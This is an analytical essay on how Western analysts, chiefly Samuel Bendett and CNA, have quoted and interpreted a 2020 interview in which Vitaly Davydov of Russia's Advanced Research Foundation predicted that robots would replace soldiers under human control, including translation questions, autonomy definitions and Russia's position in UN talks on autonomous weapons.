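# How Western analysts have read Vitaly Davydov's statements on Russian military AI

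## What Davydov said in April 2020, and for whom he spoke

On 21 April 2020 the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti published an interview with Vitaly Davydov, then deputy general director of the Advanced Research Foundation (ARF; FPI in its Russian initials), a state body that funds high-risk defence research. Davydov predicted that robots would gradually replace soldiers, while people would set the robots' tasks and control their actions. Western specialists on the Russian military have treated this passage, which is three sentences long in English, as a sign of where Russia is heading with robotic weapons and artificial intelligence (AI). Samuel Bendett and his colleagues at CNA, a federally funded research organisation that serves the US Navy and other defence agencies, have used it most.

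### The remark and its translations

*Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Edmonds, Bendett et al., 2021), a CNA study for the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, gives the fullest English version of Davydov's remarks. He begins by saying that neither Russia nor any other country will give up combat robots as long as "we do not want people to continue to die" in battle. He frames a moral argument as a forecast, implying that whoever wants fewer deaths will have to use robots. The argument has a gap, because a robot that spares one side's soldiers can still kill the other's, and in the quoted passage Davydov does not say whose deaths he means.

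He then says that robots "can act faster, more accurately and selectively than people", in CNA's wording. He offers no test result for this, and the claim fits some robots much better than others. A machine that a soldier steers by radio reacts no faster than the soldier and selects nothing. A robot can be faster or more selective than a person only where software does part of the spotting, aiming or choosing.

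He then predicts that robotic "brethren" will "gradually begin to supplant living fighters", the line that made the interview well known. The words "gradually" and "begin" soften the prediction, and he doesn't say when it will happen or how much of the fighting robots will do. The Russian Ministry of Defence (MOD) had been much more specific. According to Nadibaidze's *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* (2022), the ministry adopted a programme in 2014 that aimed to make 30 percent of combat power robotic, or partially or fully autonomous, by 2025.

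The passage ends by saying that a person "will set the task" and retain control of what the robots do. CNA's translators put "retain" in square brackets, which normally means that they supplied the word, so the suggestion that people will keep a control they already have may be partly theirs. The English also doesn't show which kind of control Davydov meant. Translators use "control" for two common Russian words, *upravlenie*, which means steering or command, and *kontrol*, which is closer to checking or oversight. An officer with the first kind directs the robot, while an officer with the second may only be watching it.

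Other translators chose slightly different words. Atherton's Forbes article *Robots Will Replace Soldiers In Combat, Says Russia* (2020) has living fighters "replaced by their robotic 'brothers'". Six weeks after the interview, Bendett spoke of "robotic brothers and sisters" at an online event of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank (CNAS, *Transcript from Russian Advances in Military Automation and AI*, 2020). The difference between "replace" and "supplant" matters little, and all three versions keep "gradually begin". The differences over the sentence about the human role matter more. Bendett left it out when he cited the passage at the CNAS event, and the opening of Atherton's article, which CNAS reposted, also lacks it. Nadibaidze kept it but made it stronger in paraphrase, writing that human control is "always required", although the word "always" does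 not appear in CNA's translation.

Part of that difference may come from RIA Novosti, which ran two items on the subject on 21 April and may have worded the point differently in each. CNA cites the interview, whereas Nadibaidze cites a news item about the ARF's view of replacing living soldiers with combat robots. This account of Davydov's words relies on the translations and paraphrases, not on the Russian text.

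CNA translates the interview's headline as "Soldiers will be replaced by terminators". *Russian Robotics* (Thomas 2021), a study by the MITRE Corporation for the US Army, translates it as "They Will Replace Live Warriors with Terminators" and names the interviewer as Dmitry Strugovets. The headline appears to condense a sentence in which Davydov speaks of "brethren", not terminators. Someone at the agency most likely changed the word, though Davydov may have used "terminators" elsewhere in the conversation. Two months later the news agency TASS interviewed Oleg Martyanov, who had headed the ARF's robotics centre, and its headline was that there would be no army of terminators, only an army of Markers.

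Defence writers regularly cite Davydov on one other subject, the Marker, an armed ground robot that the ARF was then developing. Global Times' *Russian Military Robot to Be Armed With Kamikaze Drones* (2020), a reprint from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports him saying, also on 21 April, that the robot would carry a rocket launcher, a machine gun and drones, and that some of the drones would destroy themselves on hitting their targets. Army Recognition, a defence news site, repeated the point about the drones and gave Davydov a further title, director of the ARF's Scientific and Technical Council. Thomas cites the "terminators" interview through a US Army digest of the foreign press, but for what it says about the Marker, not for its prediction about soldiers. As far as these citations show, the Western discussion of Davydov's views goes back to a single interview and the news reports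 around it.

### The Advanced Research Foundation

The Russian government set up the ARF in 2012 as an answer to DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds speculative military technology. Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister who initiated it, called it a "scientific and technological predator". Nadibaidze says its work falls under three themes: the soldier, the weapon and the cyberweapon of the future. In 2020 it had about 40 projects under way with laboratories and universities across the country, and she estimates its 2021 budget at 63 million dollars. That is roughly 1.5 million dollars a project, enough to build a prototype but not a fleet. She also reports that some Russian observers doubt the comparison with DARPA because they think the ARF mostly supports ideas developed elsewhere and does not start its own projects.

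The foundation aimed from early on to move people out of the line of fire. In August 2013 it agreed to finance a "soldier of the future" project at the Kurchatov Institute, a state research centre. The Moscow Times' *Kurchatov Institute Developing Robot Soldiers* (2013) reports that a representative of the foundation denied plans to build a cyborg and said the purpose was to withdraw the human as far as possible from enemy fire while "giving him control of the robotic devices fighting for him". Edmonds and colleagues quote the ARF's director, Andrei Grigoryev, who in 2016 similarly forecast "a war of operators and machines", in which the soldier slowly turns into an operator and leaves the battlefield.

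Davydov's remark was therefore close to his organization's policy. The 2013 statement already included both robots that fight and a person who controls them. Davydov added the claim, at least in the passages that analysts quote, that robots would do a soldier's work better than a soldier could.

The ARF built the Marker combat robot with the firm Android Technology, the developer of the humanoid robot Fedor, as a test bed for weapons, sensors and control software. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Pursues Artificial Intelligence for Military Application*, the design aimed to reduce the operator's role and give the machine more autonomy, although a soldier could also control it remotely. In remarks in dfnc.ru's *Combat Robot "Marker" to be Completed in 2021*, Davydov said that the project should end with a demonstrator of five robotic platforms, carrying small arms, grenade launchers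 and launch tubes for drones in various combinations.

Davydov made clear that the ARF would not decide whether the army ever received such a robot. In the same remarks, he explained that the foundation studies technologies and proves that they could produce weapons, and "relevant governmental customers" then choose what to build. For that reason, he said, the ARF keeps in close contact with the MOD, the National Guard, the Federal Security Service and the ministries responsible for industry and for emergencies.

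The MOD also has its own robotics bodies. Nadibaidze mentions a research and testing centre for military robots, which dates from 2012 like the ARF, and the ERA technopolis, a research town on the Black Sea that the ministry opened in 2018. Sergei Shoigu, then the defence minister, personally led a commission to give the ministry's departments a common approach to robots. ERA cooperates closely with the ARF, and in July 2020 Grigoryev told TASS that MOD units would take part in the Marker's next running and firing trials. So Davydov was probably well informed about what the military wanted. But he held no post in the ministry, and he spoke for an organisation that develops robots and similar technology and therefore has an interest in their future.

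That distinction is easy to miss. Forbes put "Says Russia" in its headline. In the CNAS talk, Bendett correctly introduced Davydov as the ARF's deputy director, but used his remark to help answer the question of how the MOD thinks about using unmanned technology.

### What "control" can mean

Davydov said that people would set the task and control the robots. How much he promised depends on how person and machine divide the work. Nadibaidze places weapons on a spectrum from remotely controlled systems, which a person steers and fires from a distance, through machines that do some things by themselves, to fully autonomous ones. She also distinguishes automation, where a machine follows a fixed script, from autonomy, where it carries out a function without detailed rules and is therefore harder to predict.

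For example, suppose a platoon has to clear a two-storey house with two gunmen upstairs and a family hiding on the ground floor. Russian tacticians whom Thomas summarises would position the soldiers about 200 metres away and use robots to scout the building, detect the enemy and perhaps open fire. In this example, the robot is an uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV) with a camera and a machine gun.

Under remote control, an operator back at the start line watches the video and drives the robot through the door. He sees the family and steers past them. Upstairs he sees a man with a rifle, then aims and fires the robot's gun. The operator makes every decision, and if the walls block the radio signal, he can't drive the robot or fire its gun. Thomas, citing an article by two Russian military authors, reports that in 2019 the Russians still trusted combat robots to open fire only under remote human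 control.

Modern War Institute's *Bureaucrat's Gambit* describes the Marker as a vehicle that travels autonomously but has a human in the loop, meaning that an operator makes the final choice of target. Such a robot could find its own way through a house, mark a man upstairs as a likely gunman and send the operator a picture, but it would hold its fire until the operator approved. The paper also describes a looser arrangement, a human on the loop, in which the robot itself selects whom to strike and the operator has the final say. The operator would then be judging the robot's choices instead of making them, and how well he could judge would depend on how many seconds he had and how clear the picture was.

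In task-setting, by contrast, the platoon commander gives the robot a goal, and the robot works out how to reach it. In Thomas's description of the Marker, which cites the Davydov interview, the operator only designates the target, and the robot chooses its route according to the terrain and then picks the most suitable weapon. Thomas does not quote Davydov directly here, so the wording may be the interviewer's. Of the Western accounts drawn from the interview, his is still the most concrete about what "set the task" might mean.

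Whether the robot counts as autonomous then depends largely on how the commander words the task. If he orders it to destroy the gunman at the left-hand upstairs window, a person has chosen the target. The US Department of Defense, in the 2012 directive that Edmonds and colleagues quote, calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets or groups of targets that a human operator has selected. If the order is to clear the house of enemy fighters, the robot has to work out for itself who is a fighter, and it may meet the family first. If it is also free to shoot based on its own conclusion, it is an autonomous weapon system, which the directive defines as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ...". This definition includes machines that a supervisor can override, so the robot would still count as autonomous if the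 commander were watching on a screen, ready to stop it.

Some Russian officers treat task-setting as a step away from control. General Zarudnitsky, the head of the General Staff's military academy, wrote in 2021 of a transition from "robot control" to "setting tasks for the robot", in the translation by Edmonds and colleagues. But Davydov mentioned control and task-setting in the same sentence, as things the same person would do.

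Official Russian terms do little to clarify what he meant. Edmonds and colleagues found no clear set of Russian definitions for military autonomy, and no firm distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous systems like the one American officials draw. Nadibaidze reproduces an MOD working definition of an "autonomous weapons system" as an unmanned piece of equipment, other than a munition, that performs its tasks "under remote control by an operator", autonomously, or by a combination of the two. Read literally, this would include the robot in the house even if a soldier remotely controlled all its movement and fire.

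## How Samuel Bendett and CNA used the remark

Samuel Bendett has cited Davydov's remark at least four times since 2020, once in the CNA report he co-wrote with Edmonds and colleagues. He treats it as evidence that Russian officials more broadly expect machines to replace soldiers in the long run, but insist for now that a person decides when to fire.

Bendett gave this reading most fully in an April 2021 interview for Breaking Defense's *Inside Russia's Robot Army*. He said MOD statements pointed to "a human firmly in the loop to make the final strike decision". The ministry reasoned that a machine cannot reproduce everything a soldier draws on when making a decision. But the ministry and the institutions around it also talked about an ever larger role for robots in combat and their "almost-inevitable full autonomy".

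In Bendett's reading, Russian officials can without contradiction want autonomous weapons eventually and support human control for now, and their talk of human control need not be meant only to reassure foreigners. All Russian ground robots and drones in 2021 worked under constant human supervision, so even an official who wanted autonomous weapons had good reason to keep a person in charge in the meantime. Bendett could also point to several Russian projects in which the robot is meant to find its own way to the target and then wait for a person to approve the strike. This design complies with the rule that a human must make the decision, and the robot's owners could later remove the approval step without redesigning the whole vehicle.

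Bendett also avoided exaggerating what Russia could do. He said all the public test data still showed an operator steering the Uran-9, a small armed robot that the army had tried out in Syria. He was responding to frequent reports that the robot could drive itself to a target chosen by a person and destroy it. He called the leadership's talk of AI weapons "mostly rhetoric and future projections".

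Bendett's reading is weak where it treats human control as temporary. By his own account, people across the MOD were saying that a robot should *never* be fully autonomous. He reasonably infers a time limit from the ministry's plans for autonomous weapons, but the officials he was summarising had not set one themselves.

### The talk of June 2020

CNAS, where Bendett is an adjunct fellow, drew attention to the remark on 30 April 2020, within nine days of the interview, by listing Atherton's Forbes article on his page. Atherton opens by saying that for Russia, robots taking over the soldier's role is "a matter of when, not if", which is firmer than anything in the quotation that follows.

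In his talk at CNAS on 4 June, Bendett asked how the MOD views the use of unmanned technology, and answered with two quotations. In the first, from 2016, ARF director Grigoryev forecast a war of operators and machines. The second was from Davydov, and Bendett already called it famous. Both men worked for the ARF, which is separate from the MOD. Bendett kept Davydov's argument about saving lives, his forecast that robots would replace people, and his claim that robots are faster, more accurate and more selective. He left out Davydov's sentence saying that a person sets the task and controls the robot.

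A few minutes later, the first question from the audience was whether Russia was more likely than the West to let AI decide on the use of weapons, and what the Russians thought about keeping a human in the loop. Bendett answered that, in the official view, "the human will always be a part of the decision-making cycle", even though the MOD was planning fully autonomous weapons. He cited Russia's position in the UN debates on autonomous weapons, and described an AI that analyses the situation and offers the best option "so that the human in the end can push the red button". He did not mention that Davydov had said something similar, which would have been useful in his answer.

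Another listener asked about law and ethics. Bendett expected the military to give an autonomous vehicle a narrow mission from which it could not deviate. He added that Russian officials spoke of the "inadmissibility of the loss of human control", and said it was unclear how they would keep to that in a fight where threats left almost no time to decide. The audience got a fair account of the official position on human control, but could not have known that Davydov shared it. Anyone who heard only the quotation would have thought he expected robots to replace soldiers and had nothing to say about who would command them.

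Bendett's other work that year is consistent with the same reading but does not draw on Davydov. In October he said on the Mind Matters News podcast *AI Development in Russia* that the military wanted weapons that could eventually work without human interference, or do 99 percent of the job and leave the last decision to an operator. His December briefing slides, *Russian Military Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Developments* (Bendett 2020), summarized the goal as a "Drive for greater autonomy, but with a 'human-in-the-loop.'"

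The phrase "full autonomy" can obscure the large difference between the two options in the podcast. At the CNAS event, Bendett said that the ARF planned to make its Marker robot "a fully autonomous weapon", and immediately added that an operator would designate its target. By the American definition, such a weapon would be only semi-autonomous. Loose use of the word "autonomous" may therefore explain some of the tension Bendett finds between Russian promises and Russian plans.

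### CNA's reports of 2020 and 2021

CNA's September 2020 newsletter, *Artificial Intelligence in Russia*, is better evidence of the Ministry of Defence's (MOD) own thinking than Davydov is. It covers Army-2020, the MOD's annual arms fair and conference, where Shoigu, the defence minister, said that Russia had created robots that "actually perform the function of a fighter, but are less vulnerable". He also announced that the ministry would sign large contracts for drones and robotic systems by the end of the year. Yuri Borisov, the deputy prime minister responsible for the defence industry, said in the same week that the human factor would only become more important, because none of these technologies works without people. *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* concludes that the standard concept for developing unmanned systems kept a human in the loop, but that the MOD was still debating fully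 autonomous operations and its research institutes were discussing an ever smaller role for operators.

The longer CNA report of May 2021 is the only work in the series that quotes Davydov's passage with the sentence on control. Edmonds and colleagues place it second of four quotations near the start of their discussion of autonomy. The first is Grigoryev's forecast, which includes a line about armies carrying out their tasks with fewer losses, and they say that Davydov "echoed" his director. The third is General Zarudnitsky's passage of January 2021 on the move from control to task-setting, in which he also describes robots acting autonomously and doing a wider range of jobs. The fourth is from Viktor Bondarev, a former commander of the Aerospace Forces, who told a newspaper in April 2021 that robots should replace people on the battlefield where possible. He pointed to Russia's shrinking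 population and said that losing a robot was no problem if it had saved lives.

Edmonds and colleagues do not claim that the first three quotations show a single development, and the quotations do not support that claim, although their order may suggest it. Grigoryev has operators running machines, Davydov has a person who sets the task and keeps control, and Zarudnitsky expects task-setting to replace control. Grigoryev and Davydov were speaking to journalists on behalf of a foundation that develops robots, while Zarudnitsky was writing for other officers in *Military Thought*, the General Staff's journal. The lines quoted from him do not reply to Davydov or suggest that he had read the interview.

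The men also give different reasons. Grigoryev, Davydov and Bondarev all argue from casualties. Zarudnitsky argues that trends in military AI make greater autonomy inevitable, so Russia has to plan for it. Edmonds and colleagues think this sense of inevitability comes from what Russians believe the United States and China intend to do. If so, it could grow or fade with events abroad, whatever Russian officials think about their soldiers' lives.

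The report's most important finding on the subject comes almost thirty pages earlier, in a discussion that does not mention Davydov. It identifies two views in official Russian statements, one that military systems will inevitably become completely autonomous and the other that people must always be in control. For the second view it cites Vladimir Putin, who said in December 2020 that AI would never replace humans and that people should treat AI systems as "faithful assistants". Borisov took the same view. Some Russian military writers worried about systems that could set their own goals and do away with the operator. Others doubted that AI could ever match a commander's judgement, since it lacks the training data to come up with inventive or risky solutions.

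Edmonds and colleagues found nobody who reconciled the two views. They wrote that it was unclear "where human control would end and where independent AI-enabled action would begin". Davydov would have been a good example, because he forecasts within two sentences that robots will take over and promises that humans will keep control, without saying where that control would end. His remark shows that the two views do not always belong to separate camps, since one official could hold both, apparently without seeing a conflict.

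The same authors judged that Russia did not yet appear able to produce the fully autonomous vehicles that the ARF had in mind.

### The citations of September 2021 and May 2023

Bendett returned to the remark four months later, in his chapter on robotics for *Advanced military technology in Russia* (2021), a study from the London think tank Chatham House. He again paired Davydov with Grigoryev, this time in paraphrase. In this version, Davydov says that the "eventual mass use" of military robots is inevitable if armies do not want their soldiers to die, and that "robotic and autonomous systems" will gradually replace human fighters. The passage that CNA translated contains neither "mass" nor "autonomous". Bendett may have taken both words from elsewhere in the interview, but "autonomous" matters because Davydov's robotic "brethren" could just as well be machines that a soldier steers by radio.

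The paraphrase omits the sentence on control, but Bendett seems to draw on it when he goes on to say that the defence ministry "nonetheless repeatedly emphasizes the need for human control over these weapons for now". His notes for this claim cite the Davydov interview again, together with the CNA newsletter on Army-2020. He attributes the forecast to Davydov and the promise of control to the ministry, and uses "nonetheless" to contrast them, although Davydov said both.

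The words "for now" also change the meaning. In CNA's translation, Davydov says that robots will begin to supplant soldiers, and immediately afterwards that a person "will set the task". He places the human role in the same future as the robots and gives no date for its end. Bendett may be right that the ministry regards human control as temporary, but this interview is poor evidence for it.

Later in the chapter he calls the discrepancy between present assurances and future plans unresolved. He also narrows it by writing that the machines would operate with full autonomy "presumably after a human operator has approved targeting designations". If the Russians intend this, a person would still choose what to attack, and the plans would be much closer to the assurances than the chapter suggests.

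Bendett (2023), in *Russian military debates AI development and use*, an article for the Azure Forum, an Irish security think tank, no longer names Davydov and cites an "often-quoted 2020 statement" by the ARF's deputy director. He keeps the claims that robots will replace human fighters and that they are faster, more accurate and more selective, but omits the argument about saving lives and the sentence on control. He also writes that robots will "eventually" supplant soldiers, where Davydov had said they would "gradually begin" to, which shifts the emphasis from the start of the process to its outcome.

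Like the CNAS talk, the article discusses human control at length elsewhere, and some of the views Bendett reports there count against the idea that such control is temporary. MOD officials wrote that the final decision always belongs to the human commander. Some Russian military thinkers went further and argued that a commander draws on a lifetime's experience, which "does not fit into any computer program in principle". That argument gives no reason to expect the human role to end when the software improves. But Bendett also cites Russian experts who think their military intends to hand decision-making over to machines completely, and others who expect people only to monitor the battle and check the robots' decisions.

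### After 2023

Bendett's 2024 CNAS report, *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West*, still gives almost the same reading. Russian military writers expect technology to "subsume and then replace human involvement in military operations" in the long term, but want humans firmly in the loop in the near term. The summary and introduction attribute this view to Russian military discourse in general and do not mention Davydov. The sources Bendett singles out include the MOD's 2014 robotics programme and its 2022 concept for AI weapons.

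Bendett also became more precise about who holds the long-term view. In June 2024 he told Fox News that "Russian futurists, Russian technologists, Russian developers" foresaw a slow move towards as little human involvement as possible, and that the military was keeping the idea as a long-term prospect. This fits Davydov, an ARF official, better than Bendett's 2020 talk, which treated him as speaking for the ministry. Bendett's paper in Muzyka, Bendett and Golts's *The Future Russian Way of War* (2025) is about the volunteers who buy and build drones, ground robots and other equipment for Russian soldiers in Ukraine, and gives no reason to revise the reading of Davydov's remark.

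### What the quotations add up to

The statements show continuity. From 2016 to 2021, several senior Russians, including Shoigu, the defence minister, and Zarudnitsky, the head of the General Staff's academy, said that robots would take over more of the fighting. Those two carry the most weight because they belonged to the military. Grigoryev and Davydov count for less than two independent sources, because Davydov was Grigoryev's deputy and repeated his forecast. Bendett's repeated citations of the remark don't make it stronger evidence, because they all lead back to the same interview.

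The four forecasts that Edmonds and colleagues quote agree on the general direction, but they do not amount to a policy. None sets a date or commits the ministry to buying anything, and the four men do not describe the same role for people. To show that the MOD had adopted Davydov's view, an analyst would need a document the ministry had approved. The 2014 robotics programme might be one, but it is classified, so outsiders cannot check what it says about replacing soldiers or controlling robots.

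The MOD adopted its concept on military AI in July 2022, and Russia made it public at the United Nations in March 2023. Two months later, Bendett wrote that it was the only official document touching on military AI that the ministry had published, and that it "enshrines human control over many aspects" of how the military uses AI. By his account, the ministry has put in writing something close to the sentence about control that he left out when he quoted Davydov.

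## Whether the remark points to full autonomy or to lasting human control

Bendett reconciles the two parts of Davydov's remark by assigning them to different periods, with human control for now and autonomous weapons later. Most other Western writers have emphasized one part. Journalists focused on the forecast that robots would replace soldiers, and two researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, reached a similar view of what Russia wants. Nadibaidze gave more weight to the promise that people would set the tasks and control the robots.

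### The Forbes article and its copies

Atherton's Forbes article, which called robot soldiers "a matter of when, not if", was more careful than its headline. A few lines later, Atherton describes Russia as trying to "augment" its military with autonomous capabilities, which suggests that human soldiers would remain. A shortened version on a Middle Eastern news site, Al Bawaba's *Will Russia Replace Human Soldiers With Robots?* (2020), is also cautious. It describes swarms of ground robots as a way for both Russia and the United States to "supplement existing human formations", and raises the ethics of letting a machine decide to kill.

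Al Bawaba nevertheless opened by saying that Russia was "reportedly aiming to replace human soldiers". Davydov had made a forecast, and his foundation had no power to replace soldiers. On the entertainment site Syfy Wire, Spry's *Will Russia deploy squads of robotic soldiers on the battlefield by 2025?* went further, referring to "autonomous robo-soldiers" and "self-aware weapons". Those terms and the year 2025 do not appear in the passage that CNA translated.

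Neither outlet includes the sentence about control. Both took the quotation from Forbes, and their writers most likely never saw that sentence, so its omission does not show that two more writers judged it unimportant.

Al Bawaba and Spry also changed what Davydov said about selectivity. He said that robots act more "selectively" than people, which could just mean that they hit what they aim at and little else. Al Bawaba turned this into "speed and accuracy in target selection", and Spry wrote of "tactical target selection". Both may have taken the phrase "target selection" from Forbes. Selecting targets is half of the American definition of an autonomous weapon, so a reader of either article would have thought that Davydov was promising one.

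Spry quotes a comment Bendett gave Forbes about the MOD's argument that robots save soldiers' lives. Bendett thought the argument assumed that an advanced machine could "eventually distinguish military targets from civilian ones". If so, it already points towards autonomy, since the machine would be telling a gunman from a bystander. But the argument works without that assumption, because a soldier who makes the distinction himself through the robot's camera is just as safe.

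### Better evidence for replacement

In the RAND report *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*, Marcinek and Han (2023) asked how much autonomy the Russian military would give machines and whether it wanted machines to replace soldiers or assist them. They concluded that it wants machines to replace soldiers, and that Russian leaders "might endorse fully autonomous systems" if these become technically feasible.

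RAND's summary of the report does not mention Davydov. *The Fight Against the Human Factor* (2023), a review on the analysis site Re: Russia, describes the report's evidence as Russian scientific articles and official documents. The report's conclusion resembles the reading that Davydov meant machines would replace humans, but it therefore has a much broader basis than his RIA Novosti interview and would be little weaker without it.

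Marcinek and Han also suggest motives that Davydov doesn't mention in the quoted passage, and these make a stronger case for autonomy than his does. His argument is about reducing casualties, which remotely controlled robots can do because their operators can stay in a shelter. But Marcinek and Han think Moscow may also want to depend less on manpower, after its troops' poor performance and low morale in Ukraine. Remote control does little about a shortage of people, since each robot still needs an operator.

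According to the same report, Russian strategists also hope that cheap robots could make their adversaries' expensive weapons uneconomical. That would take large numbers of robots. In another comment to Forbes, repeated by Al Bawaba, Bendett said the MOD was discussing swarms and that the ARF's Marker robot was the platform for testing them. One soldier cannot steer thirty robots and would struggle to approve every shot they fire, so an army that is short of people and wants swarms has good reason to let the robots make more of the decisions.

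The ARF's description of its work also favours this reading. iHLS, an Israeli security news site, quotes the foundation as expecting combat robots to work more autonomously, "with a gradual reduction in the role of the operator". So Davydov's employer wanted both to take soldiers off the battlefield and to leave the robots' operators with less to do. CNA found similar plans at the MOD, which envisaged that the Altius, a long-range drone then in development, would plot its own route, avoid air defences, and find and attack command centres and missile launchers without an operator. But when CNA described these plans in 2021, operators still controlled Russian military drones at every stage of flight.

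Some readers overstated the certainty of the RAND report's conclusion. Elhefnawy's (2023) blog post, *The Russian Armed Forces' Robotization Aspirations*, summarises the report as finding an "apparently greater willingness" than in the West to let robots kill with no human in the loop. Re: Russia's summary states without qualification that the Russian military "is willing" to grant robots greater autonomy in combat. Marcinek and Han's own summary uses "might" and includes a condition that Russia was far from meeting. According to Re: Russia, Russian researchers found that robots often broke down, performed worse than systems with human operators, and cost too much for mass use.

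### Nadibaidze's case for an open debate

Nadibaidze discusses Davydov under the heading of ethics, citing him for both the argument about saving lives and the need for human control. Many Russian officials, like Americans, use the argument about lives to justify more autonomy, but the need for human control is a reason to limit it. Because Davydov makes both points, his statements are good evidence for her view that Russians have not settled how far to trust machines.

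Nadibaidze finds the same hesitation in other Russian statements. Sergei Abramov, an industrial director at the state arms group Rostec, said in 2019 that many weapons the company was developing could decide on a target, but that much still depended on the operator. He said a person must be "100% certain that the target is right" before switching a weapon to full autonomy. Nikolai Patrushev, the secretary of Russia's Security Council, called that year for rules on military AI, and in 2021 his colleague Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, urged restrictions on some uses of AI. Nadibaidze also mentions Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a satellite warning of an attack was false. She thinks the memory of this incident makes Russians less ready to trust technology with important decisions.

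On the other side she places people in the military, including Shoigu, who predicted or encouraged a smaller human role. She concludes that Russia's political, diplomatic and military communities were still debating autonomy, and that it would be too simple to assume Russians ignore the ethical questions that people discuss elsewhere.

Her reading has the advantage of using the whole passage. Davydov forecast that robots would supplant soldiers, and in CNA's translation his next sentence begins with "But", so he seems to have meant it as a limit on the forecast. The idea was not new at the foundation, as its 2013 statement in The Moscow Times shows.

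Nadibaidze also cites Patrushev and Medvedev, who wanted rules of some kind, but she reports nothing from them about who should decide on an attack. She shows that some influential Russians wanted people to keep control, but she does not claim that they would win the debate, which was still open when she published in January 2022.

### What "task" and "control" leave open

The word "replace" can mean taking soldiers out of the line of fire or taking people out of the decision to attack, and separating these meanings makes both readings easier to judge. Remote control takes soldiers out of the line of fire but leaves every decision with a person. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) discusses a recent case in which remotely controlled ground robots took the position. The robots did a job that infantry normally do, but people still decided when to fire.

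Robots can replace soldiers without being autonomous. Re: Russia misses this distinction when it infers that the Russian military will give robots more autonomy because it wants them to replace soldiers. Davydov's forecast does not imply greater autonomy either. If he had said only that robots would replace living fighters, he could still have been describing an army of remotely controlled machines.

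Davydov's promise that a person will set the task is equally inconclusive, because a task can be narrow or broad. The platoon commander outside the two-storey house would be setting the task whether he named one gunman as the target or ordered the robot to clear the building.

The Surface naval mine, which Russian news reports said the navy was testing, shows how a broad task might look in practice. According to CNA, the mines identify ships by their sound and magnetic field and can be ordered, for example, to ignore minesweepers and wait for landing ships. An officer would choose the type of ship to attack, perhaps days ahead, and the software would then select the specific target. This fits the remark that "a person will set the task", but it is also close to what critics of autonomous weapons fear.

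Ordinary command works in much the same way. A captain who tells a platoon to hold a bridge sets its task and controls it, yet each soldier decides for himself when to shoot. Davydov said that robots would replace fighters, but he did not say that they would replace captains. If robots take over the soldier's job, they also take over many of his decisions about whom to shoot, while the captain still sets the tasks. On this view the remark contains no tension, and it supports the replacement reading more than Nadibaidze's.

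The word "control" could rule that out, but only in some of its senses.

| What "control" could mean | Who decides on each attack | Which reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Steering the robot and firing its weapon | The operator | Lasting human control |
| Approving each attack the robot proposes | The operator | Lasting human control |
| Watching the robot, with the power to stop it | The robot, unless the supervisor steps in | Either, depending on how much time the supervisor has |
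| Setting limits beforehand and checking the results | The robot | Full autonomy |

Steering fits the passage worst, because an operator who drives a machine himself doesn't need to set it a task. Approval fits better. The robot could spot and track a target faster than a soldier and then wait for a human's approval, though waiting would reduce its speed advantage. Supervision also fits, and Russians have tried something like it. Nadibaidze, citing the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, describes an experiment in which a drone found a target and sent its coordinates to a ground robot, which then decided whether to attack. The operator watched through the robots' cameras, but her account doesn't say whether he could have stopped the attack.

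Abramov's remark describes another arrangement, in which the operator confirms the target and then hands the weapon over to its own software. Whether that is control depends on what changes before the weapon arrives. Little will change if the target is a bunker, but a truck may drive off and a bus may take its place.

Davydov's promise does rule out a robot that chooses its own goals and a command system that gives robots their orders with no person involved. The second possibility is plausible, since CNA reports that the MOD expected its automated command system, which people were still operating in 2021, to eventually detect targets and distribute missile strikes without human intervention. At the top of the military, by contrast, CNA found that the National Defense Management Center, the ministry's command hub in Moscow, would use AI to inform decisions that people would still make.

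*How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Russian ideal as a single digital loop that joins sensors, commanders and weapons. In such a loop, the person who sets a robot's task may be far from the fighting and may know only what the software has shown him. He would count as in control under any of Davydov's wordings, but he might rarely have grounds to overrule the machine.

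Full autonomy and human control differ in who picks the individual target, whether a person must approve the attack, and whether that person could stop it in time. The remark doesn't specify any of these, so Western analysts who are confident in either reading are relying on something other than the remark.

### Russia's position at the United Nations

Russian diplomats' position at the UN has the same two parts as Davydov's remark. In papers that Nadibaidze cites, they told the expert group on autonomous weapons that Russia does "not doubt the necessity of maintaining human control over the machine". They also argued that future autonomous weapons could be more reliable and avoid some of the mistakes human operators make, if people supplied them with adequate data. At a session in September 2021, they presented machine vision and AI as superior for solving operational problems.

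The delegation opposed a ban and any other new regulation, and wanted the talks to cover only "fully autonomous" systems. A robot that chose its own targets under human supervision might then fall outside the talks, depending on how the negotiators defined "fully". Control "over the machine" is as vague as Davydov's control over the actions of robots. It could mean approving every attack, or just being able to switch the machine off.

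The MOD's concept on military AI, public since March 2023, carries more authority than an interview because the ministry adopted it. But Bendett says only that it provides for human control over "many aspects" of military AI, and he does not say whether these include the decision to attack. Some of the Russian thinking he describes foresees officers doing little more than monitoring the battle and "the issuance of attack commands". Officers in that role could still say that they control the robots. Even the task-setting that Davydov promised may not be permanent. Bendett writes that the ministry's researchers regard setting goals as a human job today, but that people could hand more of their functions to AI as the systems grow.

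Russia's most recent statements concern whether to have binding rules at all. In November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the expert group meets, held a review conference in Geneva. The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a Reuters report, had predicted that both countries would resist negotiations on legally binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By that Friday, the headline of Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) named only Russia.

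Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and Løvold points out that they did not settle its content or legal status. The Russian daily Kommersant's *Россия, США и Израиль выступили против запрета «роботов-убийц»* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had wanted a protocol within a year, and that several dozen more favoured strict regulation. Russia, the United States, Israel and some others called these demands premature and excessive, and the conference postponed the matter until 2028.

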